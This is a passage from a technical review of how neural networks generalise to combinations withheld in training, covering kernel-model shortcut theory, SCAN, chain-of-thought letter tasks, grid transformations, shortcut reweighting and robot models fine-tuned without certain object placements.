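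Lippl and Stachenfeld found that failing models relied on the context in this way and memorised much of the rest. However, a simple rule fits all 54 training cases without any memorising. It counts context 1 as a vote for class 1, context 2 as a vote for class 2, and each feature as a vote for its own class, then picks the class with the most votes. In the withheld cases the two features disagree, so the context decides the result, and the rule is wrong every time.

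CD-2 is milder and withholds four pairs per context instead of nine, those formed from two values of each feature. Context alone gives the right answer for 18 of the 32 training cases left in each context, or 56%. The training set also contains 10 cases that contradict the majority rule. CD-1 withholds one pair per context, which lowers the accuracy of context alone to 18/35, or 51%.

### Why each model scored 100% or 0%

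On each split, every kernel model scored either 100% or 0% on the withheld cases because the task is symmetric. Swapping values within a class, or swapping the two contexts along with the features and classes, turns any withheld case into any other. A model that compares inputs only by how many components they share must therefore get all of these cases right or all of them wrong.

A model's score depends on how strongly its representation encodes each kind of conjunction. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this strength salience and scale it so that the saliences of the three single components, the three pairs and the full conjunction add up to 1. As in the random features models of the previous section, gradient descent favours small weights. The model therefore relies more on conjunctions with high salience, which need only a small weight to affect the output.

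The next table shows calculated outputs for three invented sets of saliences. The model is a kernel classifier with the smallest weights that give every training case an output of at least 1 in the right direction. A negative output means a wrong answer.

| Each single component | Each pair | Full conjunction | Output on withheld CD-3 cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0% |
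| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.88 | −0.09 | 0% |

The correct solution consists of context-feature pairs, so the model needs those pairs. When single components dominate, the model follows something close to the majority rule. When the full conjunction dominates, it mostly memorises the training cases, and the little it generalises to new cases still favours the wrong answer.

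As a random network gets deeper, single components lose salience, the full conjunction gains it, and the pairs first gain it and then lose it. In the limit of infinite depth, a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity (the function that each unit applies to its input) encodes only the full conjunction, which makes the network a lookup table. Gaussian and rectified quadratic nonlinearities give the pairs particularly high salience. Small design choices can therefore move a network from 0% to 100% on CD-3. On CD-2 and CD-1, only networks with very low pair salience failed.

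### The memorisation leak

A kernel model can also learn the right rule and apply it too weakly. In symbolic addition, each of two components stands for a hidden number from −4 to 4, and the model has to output the sum. Suppose training includes only the 17 pairs in which at least one number is 0. The model fits them exactly, but on the other 64 pairs it outputs m times the right answer, where

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

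Here S is the salience of a single component, and p is how many numbers appear in training with every possible partner. The formula assumes that these p numbers average zero, as do all the possible numbers. With S = 0.4 and p = 1,

m = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 2/3.

The pair (3, 0) shows why a third of the answer is missing. The two single components have a salience of 0.4 each, which leaves 0.2 for their conjunction. The model divides the answer, 3, between the component "3" and the conjunction "3 with 0" in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2, so the component gets 2 and the conjunction gets 1. For the new pair (3, 3), each component contributes 2 and no conjunction is available to supply the rest, so the model outputs 4 instead of 6.

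Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. It shrinks as p grows. With S = 0.4, m is 0.80 for p = 2 and 0.86 for p = 3. The leak disappears if the representation has no conjunctions, because S is then 0.5 and m is 1. It is the same whether the new numbers lie between the training numbers or beyond them. Unlike the context shortcut, which reverses the answer, the leak leaves the sign of the output unchanged here, so a test that only checked whether sums were positive or negative would miss it.

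### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three kinds of image network with ordinary backpropagation. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the whole image. Residual networks are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. Vision transformers take in an image as a set of patches. Each component was now a picture drawn at random from a category. The convolutional networks received handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other two received small photographs from CIFAR-10. In each of ten experiments, the researchers reshuffled which category played which role, so that chance resemblances between categories would not decide the result.

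All three kinds of network scored better than chance on CD-1 and CD-2 and worse than chance on CD-3, as the theory predicts. They had 30,000 to 40,000 training images, so a shortage of examples does not explain the low scores on CD-3.

When the two digits were closer together or overlapped, the convolutional networks' accuracy on CD-3 rose from below chance to about 50%, but their accuracy on the milder splits fell. The networks also relied less on the context. They scored higher on CD-3 because they followed a wrong rule less strongly, and they were no closer to learning the right one.

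The addition task gave similar support. The networks' sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, which moved towards 1 with more training combinations and more distance between the images. Adding fully connected layers to the convolutional network made it generalise worse. However, the measured factors did not match the formula exactly. The salience of single components changed substantially during training, so the networks were not true kernel models.

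Changing internal features can help. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small ReLU networks from tiny starting weights, which makes the features change more. These networks solved transitive equivalence, and their units had developed identical weights for equivalent items. A convolutional network also improved on the task when the digits were far enough apart. But the small ReLU networks still failed CD-3 because of the context shortcut. Learning new features therefore removes one of the theory's restrictions but not the bias.

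A harder check used 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to represent the position, size and shape of simple figures separately. These representations violate the assumption about similarity. With four values per feature, most models scored above chance when one pair was missing but below chance when the whole quarter was missing. In the latter case, context alone again predicts 2/3 of the answers. The predicted link between salience and the memorisation leak did not appear.

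### When the training data contain an exception

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) applies the kernel theory to a rule with one exception. A model learns a ranking of nine items from neighbouring pairs (1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on). It also learns that 6 beats 4, which creates a loop. The rest of the ranking still holds, so the model should infer that 3 beats 7.

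Kernel models can do this, but some reliably rank 7 above 3. The preference for small weights explains the mistake. Items 1 to 4 must descend in rank by one step each, and so must items 6 to 9. The smallest ranks that achieve this are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for each group, which puts item 3 at −0.5 and item 7 at 0.5. Keeping these ranks would require large corrections inside the loop, so actual models compromise between small ranks and small corrections. The more strongly a model encodes conjunctions, the less weight the corrections need and the more likely it is to reverse items 3 and 7. Without the exception, kernel models never make this mistake unless they encode only conjunctions, in which case they do not generalise at all.

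Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned four pretrained language models on such rankings, presented as sports teams or poker hands. All the models generalised well within each part of the ranking, but across the loop some did well and others scored below 50%. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights or weight changes that often improves performance on familiar kinds of data, made performance across the loop worse. When the researchers trained only the models' output layer, a strong enough penalty pushed accuracy on comparing items 3 and 7 below chance, as the theory had predicted.

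### Wider coverage of combinations

The simplest remedy is to train on more of the missing combinations. Moving from CD-3 to CD-2 adds five of the nine missing pairs in each context, which raises accuracy from 0% to 100% for many kernel models.

Larger experiments support the same remedy for vision. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained residual networks to name two attributes of an image, such as shape and colour. Even with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Training on more combinations worked much better. Accuracy on new ones was at chance when training covered less than 10% of combinations, reached 60% to 80% at moderate coverage and passed 90% on most datasets above 75% coverage. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the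 researchers used the test set to choose when to stop training.

The experiment with four times the data was also an extreme case, because each shape appeared in only one colour. Colour alone identified the shape perfectly, so more such images could not have taught the network which attribute to name.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on the trade-off between variety and quantity. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and these had to draw a requested shape in a requested colour. The researchers kept the total number of images fixed, so covering more combinations meant fewer images of each. Accuracy on new combinations still rose as more combinations were covered, while adding images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. With about 15,000 images, accuracy was near 40%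 when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more.

Other pairs of attributes mostly followed this pattern. For colour and number, accuracy on the number of objects was 38% at both 25% and 50% coverage, then 97% at 75%. However, wider coverage also meant more images in total in these comparisons. Shape and number were an exception, as only 10% of images had the right shape even at 75% coverage. Most of the images contained touching objects that the scoring program counted as one, so measurement error may explain part of this failure.

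*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) also reports that accuracy on new combinations falls as more of them are withheld, at every dataset size tested and especially for spatial relations. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), accuracy on new combinations also fell as training became less varied, but accuracy on familiar combinations rose, so testing only familiar combinations would have hidden the decline.

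The percentage of combinations covered in training is, by itself, a poor predictor of performance on the rest. CD-3 includes 54 of the 72 combinations, or 75%, and networks still score below chance on the others. Sethi and colleagues got almost perfect results for several pairs at the same coverage. They chose combinations at random, which usually leaves examples in every region, whereas CD-3 removes one whole region and with it all the evidence against the majority rule. Their task also differed in that models had to produce each attribute as requested, and no attribute changed what another meant.

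Representing an image as a sum of one vector per attribute is an advantage in tasks like these. Uselis and colleagues found that networks trained on varied combinations tended to form such representations. They proved that with an ideal representation of this kind, two combinations per attribute value are enough to classify all the others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a partial converse for attributes with two values. For a linear classifier to work equally well whichever valid set of combinations it trains on, the representation must be such a sum, and changing different attributes must move it in perpendicular directions.

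Large pretrained image models only partly have this structure. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, sums of attribute vectors explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models closer to this structure were more accurate on new combinations of attributes. This is a correlation across existing models, so it does not show that making a given model more additive would improve it.

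### Reweighting examples that contradict the shortcut

When a few training examples contradict a shortcut, researchers can give them more weight. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes a standard method. If a fraction ρ of the examples agree with the shortcut, each of those gets a weight proportional to 1/ρ, and each of the others gets a weight proportional to 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.95 and the same constant of proportionality for both weights, one contradicting example counts as much as 19 that agree. When ρ = 1, the second weight is undefined and there are no contradicting examples to apply it to.

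Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that detects images in which the bird and background probably don't match the usual pattern and gives them more weight. It raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on the common groups by one to two points. These results come from a single training run. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns the weights automatically. The weights rose for rare groups such as landbirds on water, and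 worst-group accuracy improved.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues removed all examples of one group at a time from Waterbirds and from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and averaged the results. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO is a widely used method that puts more weight on groups with high error, and CRM is the researchers' own method.

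| Method | Waterbirds, all groups | Waterbirds, one withheld | CelebA, all groups | CelebA, one withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.3 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 39.0 |
| Group DRO | 87.3 | 42.3 | 91.0 | 67.8 |
| CRM | 86.0 | 78.7 | 89.0 | 81.8 |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO's 25-point advantage over ordinary training disappeared. It kept some of its advantage on CelebA, perhaps because the remaining groups still provided some evidence against the shortcut.

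In the context task, reweighting the CD-3 training cases cannot make up for the missing examples, because the majority rule fits every case that remains. Reweighting could only count against the rule "answer from the context", which a third of the cases contradict. Doubling the weight of those cases would make the context useless on its own. In CD-2, 10 training cases contradict the majority rule, and these could receive more weight.

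Even then, reweighting would not change a kernel model trained by gradient descent until it fits every example exactly. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit all the examples, and these are the same however much each example counts. Reweighting can matter when training stops earlier, when a penalty prevents an exact fit, or when the network's features change.

When the training data contains no counterexamples to reweight, new ones can be added. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), an image classifier had learned to respond to an irrelevant patch, and adding the patch changed its answer on 33.5% of test images. Further training on counterexamples reduced this to about 10%, a larger reduction than training on comparable images without the patch achieved. Some of the dependence remained, since a classifier that had never learned the shortcut changed its answer on only 1.2% of images.

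CRM, the method from Mahajan and colleagues, can manage without examples of the missing group because it assumes additivity. It learns one score for each bird type and one for each background, and adds them. The score for a waterbird on land then follows from the three groups in training:

waterbird on land = waterbird on water − landbird on water + landbird on land.

The method must also estimate a correction for the missing group, because these scores alone do not determine how probable the group is. Without this step, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 78.7% to 55.7%. CRM needs background labels for the training images. It works only for combinations that can be reached by adding and subtracting familiar ones, a limit that Mahajan and colleagues proved is unavoidable under their assumptions.

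## Sequences of operations never combined in training

Some tasks require operations in a set order, such as walking twice and then turning left. Each operation works on the result of the one before it, so a network that has learned every operation may still fail when one appears at a point in the sequence where it never appeared in training.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Its dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, and a network has to translate each one into a sequence drawn from six actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks in which one part processes the command word by word and another outputs the actions one by one. A translation counts as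 correct only if the whole sequence is right.

When Lake and Baroni withheld a random fifth of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the withheld commands correctly. Training on just 4% of the commands, about 840, was enough to reach about 93%. The networks did much worse when the researchers withheld commands by length. After training on every command that needs up to 22 actions, the best network correctly translated only 20.8% of those that need 24 to 48. Its score rose to 60.2% when the researchers supplied the correct output length, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

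In another test, the word "jump" appeared in training only as a command by itself. The networks also trained on all the commands for other actions, including "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". They failed badly when they then had to translate longer commands containing "jump".

Random guessing would also fail, because "jump around left after jump twice" requires ten actions, and with six possible actions there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences of that length. As on other open-ended tasks, a score near zero therefore does not show whether the networks followed a wrong rule.

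The training data allows the networks to learn a wrong rule. JUMP was always the only action in its sequence, so "JUMP always occurs alone" fits the data as well as "jump works like walk". In a companion test, the command "turn left" also appeared in training only by itself, but Dessì and Baroni note in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) that recurrent networks already did very well on it. A likely reason is that the action LTURN still occurred in other training sequences, such as LTURN WALK for "walk left", which gave the networks practice in combining it with other actions that they didn't get for JUMP.

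### Later methods on SCAN

Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks handled new SCAN combinations better than recurrent ones. However, the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, and *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) interprets this as a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

A good SCAN score can also be misleading. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, so that a network receives the actions and must produce the command. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

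Other researchers changed the training data through data augmentation, which creates extra examples by recombining parts of existing ones, for instance by replacing "walk" with "jump". This can work well, but the augmented data may include combinations that were meant to be withheld from training.

Meta-learning changes the training data in a different way. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a network on many small tasks in which the meanings of words change from one task to the next. "Jump" might mean WALK in one task and RUN in another. Each task includes a few examples that reveal the current meanings. Memorising a fixed meaning for "jump" doesn't help, so the network has to learn to work out a word's meaning from the examples and use it in new commands.

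Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026), in *COGITAO*, list meta-learning among several methods that have achieved good results on SCAN, but they see no consensus on the best architecture for compositional tasks. Meta-learning also makes the test more like training. The test commands are new, but throughout training the network has practised using words in combinations after learning their meanings. The recurrent networks that originally failed had no such practice. The success of meta-learning shows that a network can learn to compose when training requires it.

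### Two operations on four letters

Language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In principle, this should help with new sequences of operations, because the model only has to carry out one at a time. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with language models they trained from scratch, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained.

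The models transform short strings of letters. Operation f1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPL becomes NCCY. Operation f2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each training example contains a string, markers for two operations, the result of the first operation and the final answer.

Zhao and colleagues compared four levels of novelty. A response counts as correct only if both the intermediate step and the answer are right.

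| Level | Example of training | Example of test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | f1 then f1 | f1 then f1 | 100% |
| New combination | f1 then f1, f1 then f2, f2 then f1 | f2 then f2 | 0.01% |
| One operation new | f1 then f1 | f1 then f2 | 0% |
| Both operations new | f1 then f1 | f2 then f2 | 0% |

In the last two rows, f2 was absent from training, so the model's failure is unsurprising. The second row is the test of compositional generalisation, and the model failed it almost completely.

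In one published example, a model trained only on f1 followed by f2 made an error when researchers asked it to apply f1 twice to HUSP.

1. It applied f1 and wrote UHFC, which is correct.
2. It then wrote the marker for f2, although the request had f1 in that place.
3. It applied f2 to UHFC and answered HFCU.

The right answer was HUSP, because moving each letter 13 places twice brings it back to where it started. The model performed two operations correctly, but the second was f2 instead of the one requested. The second marker had always been f2 in training, so copying the marker from the request and writing f2 every time gave identical results. Marcus's copying network had the same problem with the last digit, which was always 0 in training.

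Training on three of the four combinations did not remove this ambiguity. If f1 followed by f1 is withheld, f2 follows every f1 that comes first in the training data. A model can learn "after f1, do f2" and needs to use the second marker only when the first operation is f2. That rule is always wrong on the withheld combination. In these tests, the intermediate step was right 100% of the time, but the final answer was right 0.01% of the time.

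The 0.01% score is consistent with a model that used the wrong operation every time, even though it is well above the 0.0002% expected from guessing the final string. Swapping f1 for f2 makes no difference if each letter is 13 places in the alphabet from its neighbours, as in ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the published score. Zhao and colleagues traced the correct answers to such strings, and there were none left when they excluded those strings.

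The result was similar across models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Adding letter reversal as a third operation raised accuracy on two withheld combinations only to 7% and 9%. When training included a pair of operations in only one order, models tested on the reverse order of f1 and f2 reached correct answers through wrong steps, because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. A later section covers this problem.

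Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained language models on the letter task. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. Both had perfect scores on familiar two-step requests but scored below 1% on requests with one or three steps.

Further training that included a tiny share of the withheld transformations, around 0.015%, quickly taught a model to handle them. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch because it extends what the model has practised without giving it a general ability to combine operations.

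### Using a single-step operation in longer sequences

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, got nearly the opposite result. Their task uses strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling every letter, removing consecutive duplicates, and moving the first letter to the end.

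The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples, of which 4,000 had one step, 600 had three and 400 had five. One of the five operations appeared only in the single-step examples, and the researchers repeated the experiment with each operation restricted in this way. Test examples had up to nine steps, so the longest were also longer than any in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

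| Operation seen only in single steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 87.1 |
| Move first letter to end | 96.5 | 91.9 | 86.9 | 80.1 |
| Remove duplicates | 97.9 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 76.7 |
| Swap letters | 96.8 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 70.7 |
| Double letters | 93.6 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 66.7 |

These scores may include test sequences that don't contain the operation in question. If the test sequences choose among the five operations at random, 13% of nine-step sequences (0.8⁹) don't contain a given operation. The conclusion still holds, because even if the model got all of those right, it must still have solved between 62% and 85% of the sequences that do contain the operation.

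Most of the difference came from writing out the steps. Liang and colleagues trained other models to give only the final answer. When the operation missing from longer training sequences was reversal, rotation, doubling or removing duplicates, these models scored between 39% and 55% on three-step problems and between 2% and 10% on nine-step problems.

Accuracy also depended on what the written steps contained. At every step, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations, so the next step resembled a new, shorter problem. When the researchers left out some of this information, average accuracy fell only from 97% to 96% at three steps, but from 85% to 68% at seven. A longer sequence gives the model more chances to lose track of which step it is on.

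Liang and colleagues also explain mathematically why written steps can help. In a simplified version of their argument, let εᵢ be the probability that step i goes wrong when all earlier steps were right. A wrong final answer requires at least one wrong step, so

P(wrong answer) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T,

where T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 2% per step, a nine-step answer is wrong at most 18% of the time, even if that particular sequence never occurred in training. Their full result bounds the model's expected loss in a similar way. It also shows that the part of the error due to limited training data grows with √(T/n), where n is the number of examples per step. Going from one step to nine would triple that part, not multiply it by nine.

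The guarantee is useful only if the individual steps resemble the training data, because Liang and colleagues add a penalty to the bound for every step whose inputs differ from those in training. Their theory is therefore compatible with the failure on HUSP. Splitting that problem into steps did not make it familiar to the model, because applying f1 to the result of an earlier f1 was itself an unfamiliar step.

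### How the training data differed

Both groups trained their models to write intermediate steps that included the remaining operations, so the different outcomes must have another cause, most plausibly the training data.

| | Letter study | Greek-letter study |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | two in the main tests | five |
| Single-step examples in the withheld-operation test | none | 4,000 |
| Longer examples | always two steps, from one to three combinations | three or five steps, from many combinations |
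| Pretrained model | in some experiments | yes |
| Training presentations when fine-tuning | about 3 million | about 15,000 |
| Accuracy on new combinations | 0.01% (8.5% for one pretrained model) | 67% to 87% at nine steps |

The variety of sequences is probably the most important difference. Four operations can form 64 three-step sequences and 1,024 five-step ones, so a model cannot predict the next operation from the previous one and has to use the list of operations. With two operations and three combinations, it can ignore the list part of the time and still make no training errors.

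Single-step examples also helped by teaching the model what the missing operation does without pairing it with another operation. Liang and colleagues trained a model only on single steps, covering all five operations. It solved 92% of three-step problems but 22% of nine-step problems. Training only on three-step problems raised nine-step accuracy to 79%, so some practice with sequences helped the model solve longer problems.

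Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the pretrained models in the letter study also failed. The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, whereas Liang and colleagues went through 5,000 examples three times and adjusted only a small set of added weights. In Elman's experiment, longer training on data with a gap erased a correct prediction about the missing case, and longer fine-tuning could have had the same effect here. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

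### Transformations of grid images

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues study the same question with images. Their program, COGITAO, places coloured objects on a grid and applies one or several of 28 transformations, such as moving, rotating, mirroring or cropping. The network receives the starting grid and a code that lists the transformations in order, and must produce the final grid. Its answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

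In one experiment, a network trained on moving objects up, rotating them, mirroring them, and every combination of these except moving up with rotating. The researchers ran five such experiments for each of three settings, with 100,000 training examples per experiment and four kinds of transformer. Each network had about a million parameters. The table gives the highest average score among the four.

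| Training | Test | Familiar sequences | New sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformations and pairs | withheld pair | 81.0% | 0.1% |
| Pairs only | withheld pair | 79.0% | 0.1% |
| Single transformations and pairs | three in a row | 84.1% | 8.3% |

The networks' incomplete mastery of the familiar sequences does not explain their failure, because one network reached 99.8% on those sequences in a longer training run but only 1.2% on sequences of three. The researchers also tested the saved version of each network that performed best on separate examples of the new sequences, which should have made the scores slightly too high.

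Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues measured "stubbornness", which is how often a network's wrong grid exactly matched what one of the training sequences would have produced. For the withheld pair of moving up and rotating, it ranged from 0% to 73% across four training runs with different amounts of data. For sequences of three made from the same transformations, it ranged from 31% to 61%. Many errors therefore came from applying a familiar sequence in full, but this doesn't explain the others.

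On the withheld pair, the networks got almost no complete grids right, even though they coloured 92% to 94% of all cells correctly. Accuracy over all cells would have hidden this failure because most cells are background. On the cells that belong to objects, accuracy was between 29% and 46%.

Neither increasing the data from 100,000 examples to a million nor enlarging the networks to 25 million parameters closed the gap. The extra data consisted of more grids for the same sequences, so this result matches the finding by Uselis and colleagues that more images of familiar combinations do little to improve accuracy on new ones. With easier transformations, where the sequences consisted only of movements in different directions, accuracy on withheld pairs rose to between 30% and 51%.

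These networks had trained on single transformations in two of the three settings, so single-step practice alone was not enough. Unlike the successful models in the Greek-letter study, they had to produce the final grid without writing out the intermediate ones. They were also far smaller and had no pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of written steps. COGITAO can supply every intermediate grid, which would allow a direct test of that effect.

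Five large language models were also tested on similar problems, with five worked examples in each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the five, solved 39 of 50 problems when the prompt included examples of the required combination. It solved 14 of 50 when the combination was new, and 24 of 50 for deeper new combinations. The combination is known to have been missing only from the prompt, since nobody outside Google knows what the model's training data contained. The drop occurred even though the prompts named the transformations in plain words.

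### Rewarding only the final output

Most of these models learned by imitation, which rewards predicting each piece of the correct output from the pieces before it. A model can do well at this by continuing familiar fragments, even if the complete sequence it produces is wrong. Fu and Liu tested whether judging the complete output would work better.

They first trained two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, by imitation, and then used reinforcement learning. For each training input, the model produces eight outputs, and each receives a reward r. The algorithm then calculates

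advantage = (r − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight,

and makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose an exact match earns 1, anything else earns 0, and two of the eight outputs are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them.

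Fu and Liu also tried a reward that gives partial credit for how many of the right components appear in the output and how well its structure matches the correct one. Besides SCAN, they used COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ, three datasets in which a model translates English into a formal language. The table shows Llama's accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Imitation only | Exact-match reward | Partial-credit reward |
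|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but mostly by two or three points. The largest gain was on longer SCAN sequences, where Qwen also rose from 18.4% to 22.7% with the exact-match reward. Overall, the simple reward worked about as well as the detailed one.

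Reinforcement learning improved results on longer sequences mainly by helping the model choose better among outputs it could already produce. With one attempt at each SCAN command, the imitation-trained model scored 11.0%, and the two models with reinforcement learning scored 18.6% and 23.9%. When Fu and Liu gave each model ten attempts and counted a command as solved if any attempt was right, the scores were almost the same, at 23.8%, 23.8% and 24.4%.

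Reinforcement learning also made imitation-trained models less likely to reproduce familiar training patterns. Fu and Liu measured this on CFQ and GeoQuery by counting how often each three-item fragment of a wrong output appeared in the training data, leaving out fragments that were also in the right answer. Fragments from models trained further with reinforcement learning were less common in that data than fragments from models trained by imitation alone.

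About three quarters of the longer SCAN commands remained unsolved even with ten attempts, and accuracy fell for all the models when the required sequence exceeded 26 actions. The best single-attempt score, 23.9%, is only slightly above a small recurrent network's 20.8% on the same split in 2017. The outputs were often close to correct. The model with partial-credit rewards included 98% of the required actions and matched the right structure at 92% of positions. But these sequences have 24 or more positions, so a few errors per hundred make most of them wrong.

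## Pretrained models fine-tuned without one category

Many of the networks described so far learned only from the examples in one experiment. A pretrained model has already learned from a large and varied collection of text, images or robot recordings before researchers fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task). When the fine-tuning data leaves out a category, the model may still handle it using what it learned earlier. However, most of the pretrained models in the previous section did little better on new combinations of operations than language models trained from scratch. On other tasks, the results range from complete failure to almost no drop in performance.

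### What "withheld" means after pretraining

Researchers who fine-tune a model can usually guarantee only that a category is missing from their own data. One example is π0.7, a robot-control model from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) presents loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a new combination of familiar skills. The company had collected no demonstrations of this task. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the robot failed without guidance and succeeded when a person coached it step by step.

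The team then searched the training data and found two related episodes, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*. In one, a different robot pushed an air fryer shut. In the other, which came from an open-source dataset, another robot put a plastic bottle inside an air fryer. The model had also learned from web data. The task was therefore not fully withheld, although the model had not been properly trained on it.

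*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings. DROID's contents are so hard to survey that researchers cannot easily guarantee a test situation is absent from it.

Uncertainty about what a model saw in pretraining makes its successes harder to interpret than its failures. If the model fails on a category missing from fine-tuning, any earlier exposure was not enough. If it succeeds, it may have combined familiar parts or seen something very similar in pretraining. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had, so researchers need to test the model both before and after fine-tuning.

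### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. They fine-tuned the publicly released pretrained model in simulation to pick up a named object from a table holding several.

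The experiment used five objects and five small regions of the tabletop. During training, each object appeared in three of the regions, which gives 15 of the 25 possible pairings. The test used the other ten. Every object and every region occurred in training, so this is a fair test of compositional generalisation. The results table gives percentages from 100 attempts of each kind.

| Measure | Trained pairings | Withheld pairings |
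|---|---|---|
| Success: the arm holds the named object at the end | 44 | 0 |
| Reach: the arm ends within 5 cm of the named object | 100 | 2 |
| Grasp anything: the arm grasps any object at some point | 57 | 31 |

The reach measure records whether the arm went to the right object, regardless of whether it picked the object up. On trained pairings, the arm always went to the right object but often failed to hold it. On withheld pairings, it went to the right object in only 2 attempts, although it grasped something in 31. If it had chosen among the five objects at random, it would have reached the right one in about 20 attempts, which suggests that it was consistently following a wrong rule.

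The rule probably ties each object to the places where it appeared in training. If a mug was always in region A, B or C, a policy (a model that chooses a robot's actions) can learn to check only those three places when the instruction mentions the mug. This works on every training example but fails whenever the mug is in region D or E. The policy must have used its cameras to some extent, since it could not pick the right one of the three regions from the object's name alone. But it seems to have learned the 15 pairings of object and region separately, much as a kernel model stores conjunctions.

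SmolVLA succeeded 90% of the time in a more typical benchmark layout, where each object had its own small region, but such a test cannot reveal the shortcut. When objects could be anywhere on the table, success fell to 2%, and increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help. With only one object on the table, success rose to 15%. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that choosing the target was the main problem. However, the arm ended near a lone object only 38% of the time, so finding objects in arbitrary positions was also difficult. The test with withheld pairings is clearer evidence about choosing the target, because all its positions are familiar.

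The researchers also tested π0.5, which has 3.6 billion parameters, but only with widely scattered objects and not on withheld pairings. Its success rate was 6% with fully random positions. But the shortcut is probably not unique to SmolVLA. *APT* (2026) cites several benchmark studies in which most vision-language-action models treated an instruction as a label for a known task and did not use its meaning.

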